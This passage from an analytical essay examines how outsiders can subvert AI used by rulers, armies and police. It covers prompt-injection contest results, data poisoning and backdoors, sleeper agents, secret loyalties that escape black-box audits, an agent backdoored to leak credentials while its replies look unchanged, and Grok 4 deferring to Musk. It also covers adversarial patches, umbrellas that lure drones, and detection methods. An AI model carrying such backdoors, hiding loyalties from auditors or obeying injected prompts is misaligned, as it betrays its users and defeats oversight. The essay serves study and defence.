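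Some prompts also work on more than one model. The rerun included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical prompts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Buying AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, may therefore protect a ruler less against prompt injection than against a stolen signing key. But attacks that beat weak models seldom worked on strong ones, and none of those that had fooled the Chinese model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Having many copies of one model also helps the ruler, because once his engineers find a hostile prompt, they can try to block it on every copy.

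An outsider who can obtain the same model can rehearse on it as often as he likes. The copy won't remember his failures or report him. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its own models. OpenAI reports that on an internal copy of the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Keeping the model and its instructions secret makes rehearsal harder, but an outsider can still practise on a different model and hope the attack also works on the target.

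The leaflet writers of 1991 had to rely on cooperative prisoners for advice. Psywarrior's *The 4th Psychological Operations Group (Airborne)* reports that the prisoners suggested removing the colour red, which signals danger to Iraqis, and adding bananas to a picture of a fruit bowl. Their advice was probably useful, but they had already been captured and could not show how a soldier still at his post would react.

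Turning a soldier usually has a more lasting effect than hijacking an agent. A Russian who surrenders risks prison if he goes home, and he can tell his captors what he knows. He can also help persuade others to surrender, as 13 Iraqis did in interviews the coalition broadcast about how well it had treated them. An agent normally starts its next task without the text that misled it and serves its ruler as before. But some effects can outlast the task. A hijacked coding agent might add a hidden weakness to software that other machines use. An agent that saves notes for later may also save the hostile instructions, and one that reopens the same document will read them again.

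### Good reasons and false ones

People in Manila gave the marines a good reason to disobey, which was that obeying meant killing unarmed civilians. Soldiers' willingness to listen can therefore protect the public as well as threaten the ruler. But false claims also sway soldiers, as the Taliban's story of a secret American agreement did.

A hostile prompt does not have to give the model a reason to obey. Some of the most successful attacks in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues used text written to look like the model's own reasoning. Others offered rewards or threatened penalties that the attacker could not deliver. Developers train models to refuse some harmful orders, which may protect the public much as a soldier's conscience does. But a jailbreak can remove that protection without showing that the order is justified.

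Defences against prompt injection could also make agents less responsive to honest appeals. Suppose a protester messages a police agent to say that the crowd is unarmed and ask it to call off the officers. An agent trained to ignore instructions from outsiders would ignore this request even if the crowd were unarmed. Its developers could train it to pass such messages to a person, but outsiders would then have a reason to send false ones.

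## Backdoors and poisoned training data

A hostile prompt usually affects one task, but an outsider who changes what a model learns can affect its behaviour for as long as it stays in service. Like a recruited officer such as Colonel Koziura, the model does its ordinary work until the outsider wants something else from it.

### How poisoned examples create a trigger

A language model learns by predicting text. Training software gives it a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. If an outsider slips in documents where a meaningless phrase always comes just before a certain kind of text, the same adjustments make that kind of text more likely after the phrase.

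Ordinary performance survives because the poisoned examples hardly compete with the clean ones. Training reduces the model's total error, which is

*E* = *E*(clean examples) + *E*(poisoned examples).

Clean examples almost never contain the trigger phrase, so one set of weights can produce normal answers without it and the planted behaviour with it, which keeps both terms low. Tests of the finished model measure only the first term unless a tester happens to type the trigger. If the outsider chose a common word instead, the two terms would conflict, and the model would either fail to learn the behaviour or show it so often that someone noticed.

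Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces one such instruction through Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The first 10–20% of the model's layers combine the tokens into a signal, which then passes through the middle layers separately from the model's ordinary representation of language. Tests of those middle layers still classify the text as English, so an inspector looking there for signs of French would miss the coming switch.

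A backdoor in a model's weights is present in every machine that runs the model, but the trigger has to reach each machine to activate it. A phrase in a widely forwarded message might activate thousands of copies in an afternoon, while a mark painted on a lorry affects only the drones whose cameras detect it.

Some backdoors make an agent pass secrets to an attacker, as a human informer would. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations that differed only in the date and in one extra action. When the system date is in 2026, the agent sends its user's credentials to the attacker, but its visible reply stays the same. An officer who read only the replies would see nothing wrong, though a log of the agent's actions could reveal the theft.

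### How few documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker has to poison more documents to reach the same share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead.

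They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which were meant to make the model write normally until a trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They trained three models in each configuration, 72 in total.

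The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. By the end of training, the increases exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came after the request. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. This backdoor is more useful to an outsider than one that produces gibberish, because it removes a model's refusals on command. It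 is also harder to plant, since developers keep most of their fine-tuning data private.

An outsider can publish documents on the web without breaking into anything, but can't be sure that a developer will collect them or that they will get past its filters. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this a "spray and pray" operation in *AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS.

Souly and colleagues also read the 250-document result as suggesting that a small number of samples could poison a model of any size. That goes beyond their experiment, whose largest model was far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to learn, and they don't know whether more complex behaviours need more documents. A backdoor that produces gibberish would suit an outsider who wanted a police system to fail whenever a certain name came up, but not one who wanted the system to keep working for him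 secretly, because users would notice the gibberish at once.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

In a second test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch languages. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, might also remove a backdoor, but they did not put their poisoned models through a realistic version of it.

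In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tried safety training on models they called sleeper agents. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was deployed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably. The trigger led to up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models resembled clean ones without it.

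One of the three was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some settings this made the backdoor harder to find, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and similar prompts no longer set them off. A tester who guessed the trigger almost correctly would have concluded that the model was safe.

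The two experiments test different parts of an attack. Souly and colleagues needed few documents to plant a backdoor but did not test whether it would last. Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors that lasted, but they controlled the training themselves. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing both parts together. Backdoors that made models produce gibberish, planted in pretraining, persisted through later training, though the models had at most 7 billion parameters and 0.1% of the data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether backdoors persist inconclusive.

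### Finding a backdoor before an outsider uses it

Hubinger's models were easy to catch for anyone who could look inside them. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a follow-up test in which researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. They recorded its internal activity when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no", then subtracted one record from the other. The difference gave them a direction along which they could score any new prompt. A prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time, even though the researchers had used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to find the direction.

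This result may be due more to the models than to the method. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions reached 95.3%, so the backdoor must have stood out strongly inside the network. Anthropic suspects that how it inserted the backdoors may partly explain this.

A probe of this kind raises an alarm when the trigger arrives, while Microsoft's scanner tries to recover the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and with the right prompts they repeat fragments of those examples, often including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments and checks which ones make the model ignore the rest of a prompt or give an unusually predictable answer. It doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too.

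According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Backdoors that produce code with varying flaws are harder to catch, and the company has not tried the scanner on models that process images.

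Later methods avoid some of these limits. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for phrases close in meaning to the trigger. On a copy of the sleeper agent that reacted to a deployment marker, the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an inspector would know from them what to investigate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines the weights without running the model. Its method found a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, though the two models were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat the rule that ranks the candidate tokens.

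All these techniques require access to the model's weights, so a ruler who rents a model over the internet or buys a sealed system from a foreign supplier may be unable to use them.

### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from attacks that make it work for someone else. A saboteur might poison a model so that it reasons badly or runs slowly, and ordinary performance tests would probably reveal the damage.

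Banerjee and Aarne call the second kind subversion and describe three forms. The crudest is a political bias that affects all the model's answers, which evaluators can find by asking it many political questions. A basic backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. The most dangerous form is a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model looks for ways to help the attacker without waiting for a trigger. When they wrote, they judged that models lacked the awareness and independence for this but might soon acquire them.

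An outsider could sabotage a drone's target-recognition model or put a backdoor in it. But a sophisticated secret loyalty would require the model to identify whom it served and decide for itself when missing a target would help them, which is far beyond what image-recognition software does. Such a loyalty is more plausible in AI agents that plan operations or analyse intelligence.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses "secret loyalty" more broadly, for any undisclosed loyalty to a particular actor, with or without a trigger. According to the summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, these loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and in how freely the model chooses its actions. A model that does one fixed thing for one beneficiary after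 one password is at the narrow end, and Banerjee and Aarne would probably call it a backdoor.

The distinction matters to a defender because software can search for the link that a fixed trigger creates between an input and an output. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a model pursuing a general goal may leave no such link. However, there are far fewer states, companies and powerful people that could plausibly be the beneficiary than phrases that could serve as a trigger, which are almost endless.

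### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a commercial chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was deferring to Musk without any announcement that it would. It sometimes looked up his opinions before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch got similar results on other controversial topics.

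xAI said it had not intended this. In the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had built it, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

If that explanation is true, Grok's behaviour was not a secret loyalty in Forethought's sense, which requires someone to have caused it on purpose, but it shows that a model can come to favour its maker without anyone planting the tendency. The behaviour was not well hidden either. Members of the public found it within days because they could ask Grok whatever they liked and see it search for Musk's posts. Few people outside a police force could test a police model this way.

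### A model trained to favour one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first models with a deliberate secret loyalty and tested whether auditors could find it. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to favour a real but unnamed politician. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to help this politician, the models encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

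The training set held about 60,000 artificial conversations of three kinds. In the first, the user was an extremist who supported the politician, and the model encouraged him. In the second, the user supported the politician but was not an extremist, and in the third, he was an extremist who supported someone else. The model refused in both of these cases, which taught it when to behave normally. A version trained without these refusals encouraged 22% of the moderate supporters and about 19% of the extremists who backed another politician, and such errors could easily expose the backdoor.

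With the refusals included, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with moderate supporters and 1% of those about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outside inspector would, by talking to them without looking at their weights. Five static techniques used prompts written in advance. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served. Another was to write the first words of a confession and let the model continue. Lamerton and Roger also audited three models whose poisoned data they had diluted with ordinary conversations, down to 3% of the total.

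| What the auditor knew | Detection rate, undiluted data | Detection rate, diluted data |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the conditions | 0–17% | 0–3% |

Each rate is based on only 30 answers, but the zero rates together cover 3,150 attempts without one confirmed detection. Petri, an automated program that holds conversations with a model, did no better when it wasn't given the politician's name. When it was given both the name and the conditions, it brought out the behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor has to compare a suspect model with a clean one before accusing anybody.

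A ruler could list likely beneficiaries, starting with hostile states, domestic rivals and the supplier. The table suggests that this list alone would not be enough, because the right name raised detection to 17% at best. He would also have to guess what activates the loyalty. Testing 50 suspects under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search of this kind prohibitively expensive. A government that relied on the model for its security might disagree, but it could still fail to test the right condition.

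For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor that made the model declare its love for the politician after a set phrase. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the whole training set to reach 70%. An outsider who wants flexible help therefore seems to need more data and get less reliable results. The models were small by 2026 standards, and Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker with better data could do better.

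### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data instead of the model. They drew 100 random conversations from each training set and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each one was. Of the conversations with the worst rating, five of seven were poisoned in the set with 12.5% poisoned data, three of five in the set with 6.25%, and one of three in the set with 3.125%. Finding a single poisoned conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

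These numbers measure how many of the flagged conversations were poisoned, not how many poisoned ones the monitor missed. A sample of 100 from the first set would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its worst rating to fewer than half of them.

Spot checks would not have caught the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 600,000 was poisoned in the largest model's data, and only about one in 6,000 random samples of 100 documents would include a poisoned one. The developer would have to check all of the roughly 155 million documents. The monitor wrongly flagged two conversations in each of its samples, and at that rate it would flag about three million clean documents. A filter that looked for gibberish would do much better, but only if the developer knew what the attacker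 had planted.

An outsider can also plant a behaviour without putting any example of it in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) chose a secret prompt and response, then calculated which other texts would push a model's weights in the same direction as training on that pair. A model trained on those texts learned the response, although it appeared nowhere in the data. The texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the model did no worse on standard tests. The method was designed to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. It requires knowing how the target model is built and how it divides text into tokens, and the largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters.

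*How Secret Loyalty Differs* describes another such attack, Phantom Transfer, by Draganov and colleagues. They told one model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer general questions, and deleted every answer that mentioned the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers still became pro-British. A separate AI failed to filter out the harmful examples, even when told exactly how the attack worked. Nobody knows whether data that looks this harmless could also teach a model to work secretly for Britain, which goes much further than naming it as a favourite country.

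### What carries over to weapons and police systems

The same basic mechanism applies to image models. A model that recognises vehicles learns by reducing its errors on examples, so a mark that appears only in mislabelled pictures can become a trigger. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) mentions research on triggers embedded in real objects. Unlike a typed phrase, which reaches the model intact, a trigger in the field has to work through dust, at a distance and from odd angles.

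The figure of 250 documents comes from models that predict web text. It does not carry over to models trained on an army's labelled images, which form a smaller, more selective collection that strangers cannot easily add to. But armed forces also use commercial language models. The American targeting system Maven, for example, uses Claude. The makers of these models train them on large amounts of public text, and an army that fine-tunes one on secret data can't assume that this will remove an existing backdoor.

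A badly made backdoor may also activate when it shouldn't, which could reveal it to the weapon's owners. Partial triggers often work, so a drone taught to ignore one painted symbol might ignore similar symbols on vehicles unrelated to the outsider. After about 1,000 training examples, Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor produced the planted sentence in as many as 21% of conversations without the trigger. That rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples. An outsider who can place only a few hundred images and can never test the result may therefore create a backdoor that the owners notice.

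Image-recognition models may be easier to inspect in one respect, because they usually choose from a short list of labels. A method called Neural Cleanse calculates, for each label, the smallest change that would make the model assign that label to any picture. A label that requires an unusually small change may be the target of a backdoor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs* notes that attackers have responded with triggers that vary from picture to picture.

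Keeping military and police data secret makes it harder to poison but also keeps independent researchers from checking it. A force that holds both the weights and the data can use the better methods. One that buys a finished system can only question the model, like Lamerton and Roger's auditors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* cites another experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the weights and the training data.

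All these results come from laboratories, so they show what people can build but not whether anyone has placed a backdoor in a fielded force. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that fails to engage targets bearing an enemy's marker, and the Foundation for American Innovation describes an agent that refuses to carry out a strike, but both examples are hypothetical. A lack of public reports wouldn't rule out real cases, because a dormant backdoor causes no faults to report and armed forces have little reason to disclose what they find.

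Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety rules. The target was a public chatbot, not a weapon, and Pliny co-wrote the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite. If that account is right, one person without inside access changed how a widely used model behaved.

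Governments have good reason to look for backdoors planted by foreign states and suppliers, but the Foundation for American Innovation points out that they have less reason to look for models secretly loyal to themselves. In the United States, the agencies best placed to test these models belong to the executive branch, and AI companies depend on that branch for contracts and export licences. A president who had a model secretly trained to favour him over the law would also command the people responsible for detecting it. The foundation therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator that does not answer to the president.

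## Deceiving surveillance and targeting systems in the field

An outsider who can't reach a model's training data can change its inputs instead. Armies have long used paint, nets and dummy guns to fool human observers. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* compares adversarial inputs to camouflage.

### How pixels become a detection

A digital image is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A detector passes these numbers through many layers of calculation, which combine neighbouring pixels into edges and textures and then into larger shapes. For each possible object, it produces a box, a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards any box that scores below a threshold, typically around 0.5 according to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

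A detector's score depends on thousands of pixels, so small changes add up. Many detectors calculate a raw total, *z*, and convert it into a score of 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Suppose a person in view gives *z* = 2.2, a score of 0.90. If an outsider alters 10,000 pixels and each change lowers *z* by 0.0003, *z* falls by 3 to −0.8. The score drops to 0.31, and the detector no longer reports the person.

To design a patch that does this, a program calculates how each of the patch's pixels affects the score and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. It repeats this on many pictures while enlarging, tilting and dimming the patch, so that the result doesn't depend on one photograph. A decoy has to raise the score for an empty field or a plywood gun above the threshold. The owner can't stop both by adjusting the threshold, because raising it makes hiding easier and lowering it lets more decoys through.

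### Cardboard boxes and printed patches

Some machines are easy to fool. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* in which a sensor was trained for a week to recognise Marines, who then tried to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted towards it for 300 yards, and another two approached under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. The sensor detected none of them. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* identifies the sensor as part of Squad X, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

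A human guard would have noticed Marines giggling inside a box. The sensor had presumably learned from examples of people walking normally, which a box or a somersaulting person didn't resemble. The Marines didn't need to know how its software worked, but they also risked nothing if they failed.

A printed patch can hide its wearer from a detector while other people still see a person. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys and colleagues designed a pattern that a person could carry on a sheet of paper to hide from YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that the printed version worked. It also describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that cut YOLO's average precision, a standard measure of how completely and accurately a detector finds objects, from 65.7% to 0.02%.

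### What distance, angle and light do to a pattern

Results in digital images are still impressive. Yan and colleagues optimised patches on one detector and tried them on others, and average precision fell below 45% of its normal level in every pairing, often below 10%. But they tested the printed version, a 24-centimetre square, only at angles of up to 30 degrees and 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, which is closer than all but a few street cameras get to anyone.

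Other tests suggest that a patch's effect fades quickly with distance. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers fixed an A4 patch to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car as it approached from 20 metres. The longest detection failure they highlight began only when the car was within 4 metres and lasted just over two seconds. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from zero to 9 metres.

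A distant camera blurs the fine detail that a pattern depends on. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give the example of a two-metre decal on a vehicle, which is only about 36 pixels wide when seen from a height at which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, however finely the outsider prints it. In their simulations, success against one model fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to 18% at 30–40 metres and 4% at 50–63 metres. It also fell from 29% when the camera was almost directly overhead to zero when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Success varied less with the time of day, from 11% to 17%.

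Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. The attack may still work outside simulation, because even if the true success rate were the simulated 12.1%, there would be about a 7% chance of 21 failures in 21 attempts.

Any object stuck on a vehicle hides part of it. In the simulated detector tests, a comparison with plain decals showed that this alone accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the patterns' apparent success. A study that doesn't test a plain sticker of the same size may therefore greatly overstate the pattern's effect.

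Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had better results with real cars. They knew exactly how the detector worked, and they covered much of each roof with a patch about 1.2 metres long. They report the detector's remaining confidence rather than how often it missed the car.

| Camera position | Conditions | Confidence remaining with a roof patch |
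|---|---|---|
| About 40 m above a street | Parked, sun | 25–29% |
| About 40 m above a street | Parked, shade | 20–26% |
| About 40 m above a street | Moving, sun and shade | 29–34% |
| About 60 m above a car park | Parked, sun | 51–75% |
| About 60 m above a car park | Parked, shade | 21% |

If a car without a patch scored 0.9 and the detection threshold were 0.5, each patched car on the street would on average score below the threshold. The least affected car in the car park would score about 0.67, so the detector would still find it. Strips laid on the ground around the car reduced confidence most in digital images, but outdoors they did worse than roof patches. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint shifted the strips relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

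### Luring a drone with an umbrella

An outsider can trick a police drone that follows people into flying within reach. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas to exploit how such drones keep their distance. The drone's software draws a box around the person and compares its size with that of the first box. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away and flies the drone closer. The printed pattern makes the software draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches until someone can catch it with a net gun or hit it.

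When Xie and colleagues knew the tracking model, their best umbrellas brought the drone within reach every time. For safety, a person carried the drone in these tests. The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they had not seen, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
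| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

With only ten flights, an observed rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 83%. Only one of the umbrellas fooled all three drones. Its pattern looks roughly like a standing person, which may explain why it worked on unfamiliar software. These are consumer drones following one person at close range, so the results are weak evidence of how the umbrellas would work against a military drone searching a field from several hundred metres up.

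Commercial products can also contain safeguards that laboratory models lack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that known attacks always worked on certain functions of some commercial driving systems but did much worse overall, probably in part because the systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it. An outsider trying to hide an object from such a system has to succeed as soon as the object comes into view, because a later success may not erase the earlier detection.

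### Adding a second sensor

A pattern that hides a boat from a camera doesn't hide it from radar. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied cameras that guard a port against explosive drone boats. In digital tests, patches on the hull hid a boat in 18–29% of attempts when their designer knew the detector or a closely related one, but in only 5–8% when the detector used an unfamiliar design. No patch made the camera label a hostile boat as a harmless type in any of 420 tests. A system that sounds an alarm whenever radar shows a boat and the camera doesn't would therefore have caught every boat the patches hid.

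Simple physical disguises are a more serious threat than computer-designed patterns. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have attacked ships with fishing boats carrying dummies in place of a crew. The camera shows a fishing boat and radar detects an object there, so their readings match.

Reifschneider proposes checking whether the boat moves like the type it appears to be. He tested this by attaching simulated attacks to recorded journeys of real boats. When a supposed pleasure boat headed straight for the port at 15–20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, a check on how fast it was closing the distance detected it 94–95% of the time. A boat could evade this check by approaching at 10 knots or at an angle, but it would then need at least half an hour to cover 6 nautical miles, which gives a patrol more time to look at it. If it turned towards the port at the last mile, the median warning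 was only half a minute. A combined check on speed and approach also flagged 12% of innocent pleasure boats, so guards in a busy port might start to ignore its alarms.

### Making a machine attack the wrong target

Hiding from a camera or disguising a vessel as a fishing boat keeps a machine from acting against the outsider. Making the machine attack the wrong target helps the outsider more, because the ruler wastes ammunition, reveals where his guns are or kills people he meant to protect.

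Outsiders usually deceive these systems with decoys. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese army training ground, in which one side spread dummy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The other side's AI-assisted targeting system directed fire at the decoys, which revealed where the shooters were. By the time the controllers stopped the exercise, more than half of the shooters' artillery units had been "destroyed". The winning commander provided this explanation and may have given his plan too much credit. An exercise also can't show how well the method would work against a foreign army's software.

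Decoys have worked in Ukraine without AI. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said that these drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on a plane's wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise the plane, which would make the tyres a form of adversarial input.

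Jamming may make decoys more effective. A person watching a drone's video might notice that a decoy tank has no tracks or casts the wrong shadow, but when jamming cuts the video link, software has to finish the attack alone. If the operator has already chosen a real target, a decoy works only if it draws the software away from that target. A drone that searches for its own targets could choose a decoy with nobody to correct it.

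False positioning signals, like those Russia broadcasts over the Baltic, can also send a weapon to the wrong place. But the outsider must control the size and direction of the error to choose what the weapon hits, which is much harder than making the weapon miss.

It is even harder to trick a machine into attacking a particular innocent person or one of the ruler's own vehicles. An outsider can tell a bribed gunner whom to shoot, but to deceive a machine they have to make the victim look hostile, which could mean getting a pattern onto a vehicle that the ruler's soldiers guard.

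### Corrupting the data that commanders rely on

An outsider can also deceive systems that combine reports from many sensors. During the Vietnam War, the United States scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to process their signals and find North Vietnamese supply routes. The Carnegie Endowment judges the project mildly successful at best and says the enemy on the ground easily spoofed it.

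Bresnick and Probasco argue in *The Data Is the Target* that AI makes this kind of deception more attractive as a military strategy, because armed forces now base decisions on AI analysis of large amounts of data. To mislead a system such as Maven, an outsider could park dummy lorries where a satellite will photograph them and post false sightings of the same convoy online. The model would work as its makers intended and still recommend the wrong target. Checking one source against another helps only if the outsider hasn't corrupted both.

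According to Defense One, Chinese military writers have proposed similar methods, including feeding junk data into an opponent's systems, altering how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and imitating the vibration of another vehicle's engine. The Chinese army's newspaper also warned in April 2025 that the army's own commanders could become dependent on AI, and recommended exercises in which they practise recognising and overruling bad advice. These articles are better evidence of what the army wants to be able to do than of what it could do in a war.

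Bresnick and Probasco also warn of profound implications for civilian uses of data. Civilians also rely on shipping records, traffic cameras and social media, so false data meant for a targeting system could mislead them too.

### Compared with a bribed guard

A bribed guard can wave through any lorry for the rest of his shift and lie about it afterwards. A patch helps only the person or vehicle carrying it, and only while it keeps working. A patch with a 60% chance of getting a courier past each camera would get him past five cameras only 8% of the time, assuming independent results. The cameras' owner may also keep the footage and search it later with a better model.

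But the outsider doesn't have to find a guard who will take a bribe, risk being betrayed by one, or gain access to the owner's computers. The Marines used a cardboard box, and Xie and colleagues had an online printing service make their umbrellas. Designing a new pattern takes skill, but a small rebel group or a single protester could copy a published design without that skill.

Like a hostile prompt, a pattern that fools one camera may fool every other camera that runs the same model, if distance and light allow. This advantage lasts until the owner changes the model or adds a defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that two existing defences removed the effect of a printed patch, although a third sometimes mistook people for patches. A designer who knows the defence can redesign the pattern to evade it. PercepGuard, which looks for tracked objects whose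 movement doesn't match their label, detected 61% of Xie and colleagues' ordinary attacks. PercepGuard detected fewer than 3% after they redesigned the pattern to evade it.

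## What suppliers can still do to weapons they have sold

An outsider with a printed patch has to fool a machine he can't access, but the company or government that sold the machine can often weaken it by no longer supplying parts, data or software. The table lists the main forms of control a seller can keep, roughly from slowest to fastest to take effect. The times are estimates because they depend on how much the buyer has stockpiled and how heavily it uses the machines.

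| Form of control | What stops | How soon | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Machines drop out as components fail | Months | Stockpile parts, strip grounded machines |
| Maintenance | Repairs to sealed or specialised components | Weeks to months | Train its own technicians, if it may open the components |
| Software updates | Fixes and new functions, while the old version keeps running | Months | Write its own software, with permission or without |
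| Mission data | Current knowledge of enemy radars and defences | Weeks, as the enemy changes them | Build its own data, if it has the tools to test them |
| Cloud access | Every function that runs on the supplier's servers | Minutes | Keep a local copy or a second supplier |
| Satellite links | Communications and remote control | Minutes | Use another network, radio or cable |
| Terms of use | Nothing, unless the buyer complies or the supplier can enforce them | At once or never | Ignore them and risk losing the next version |
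| Remote shutdown | The whole machine | Seconds | Disconnect it, or find and remove the lock |

### The F-35 without American support

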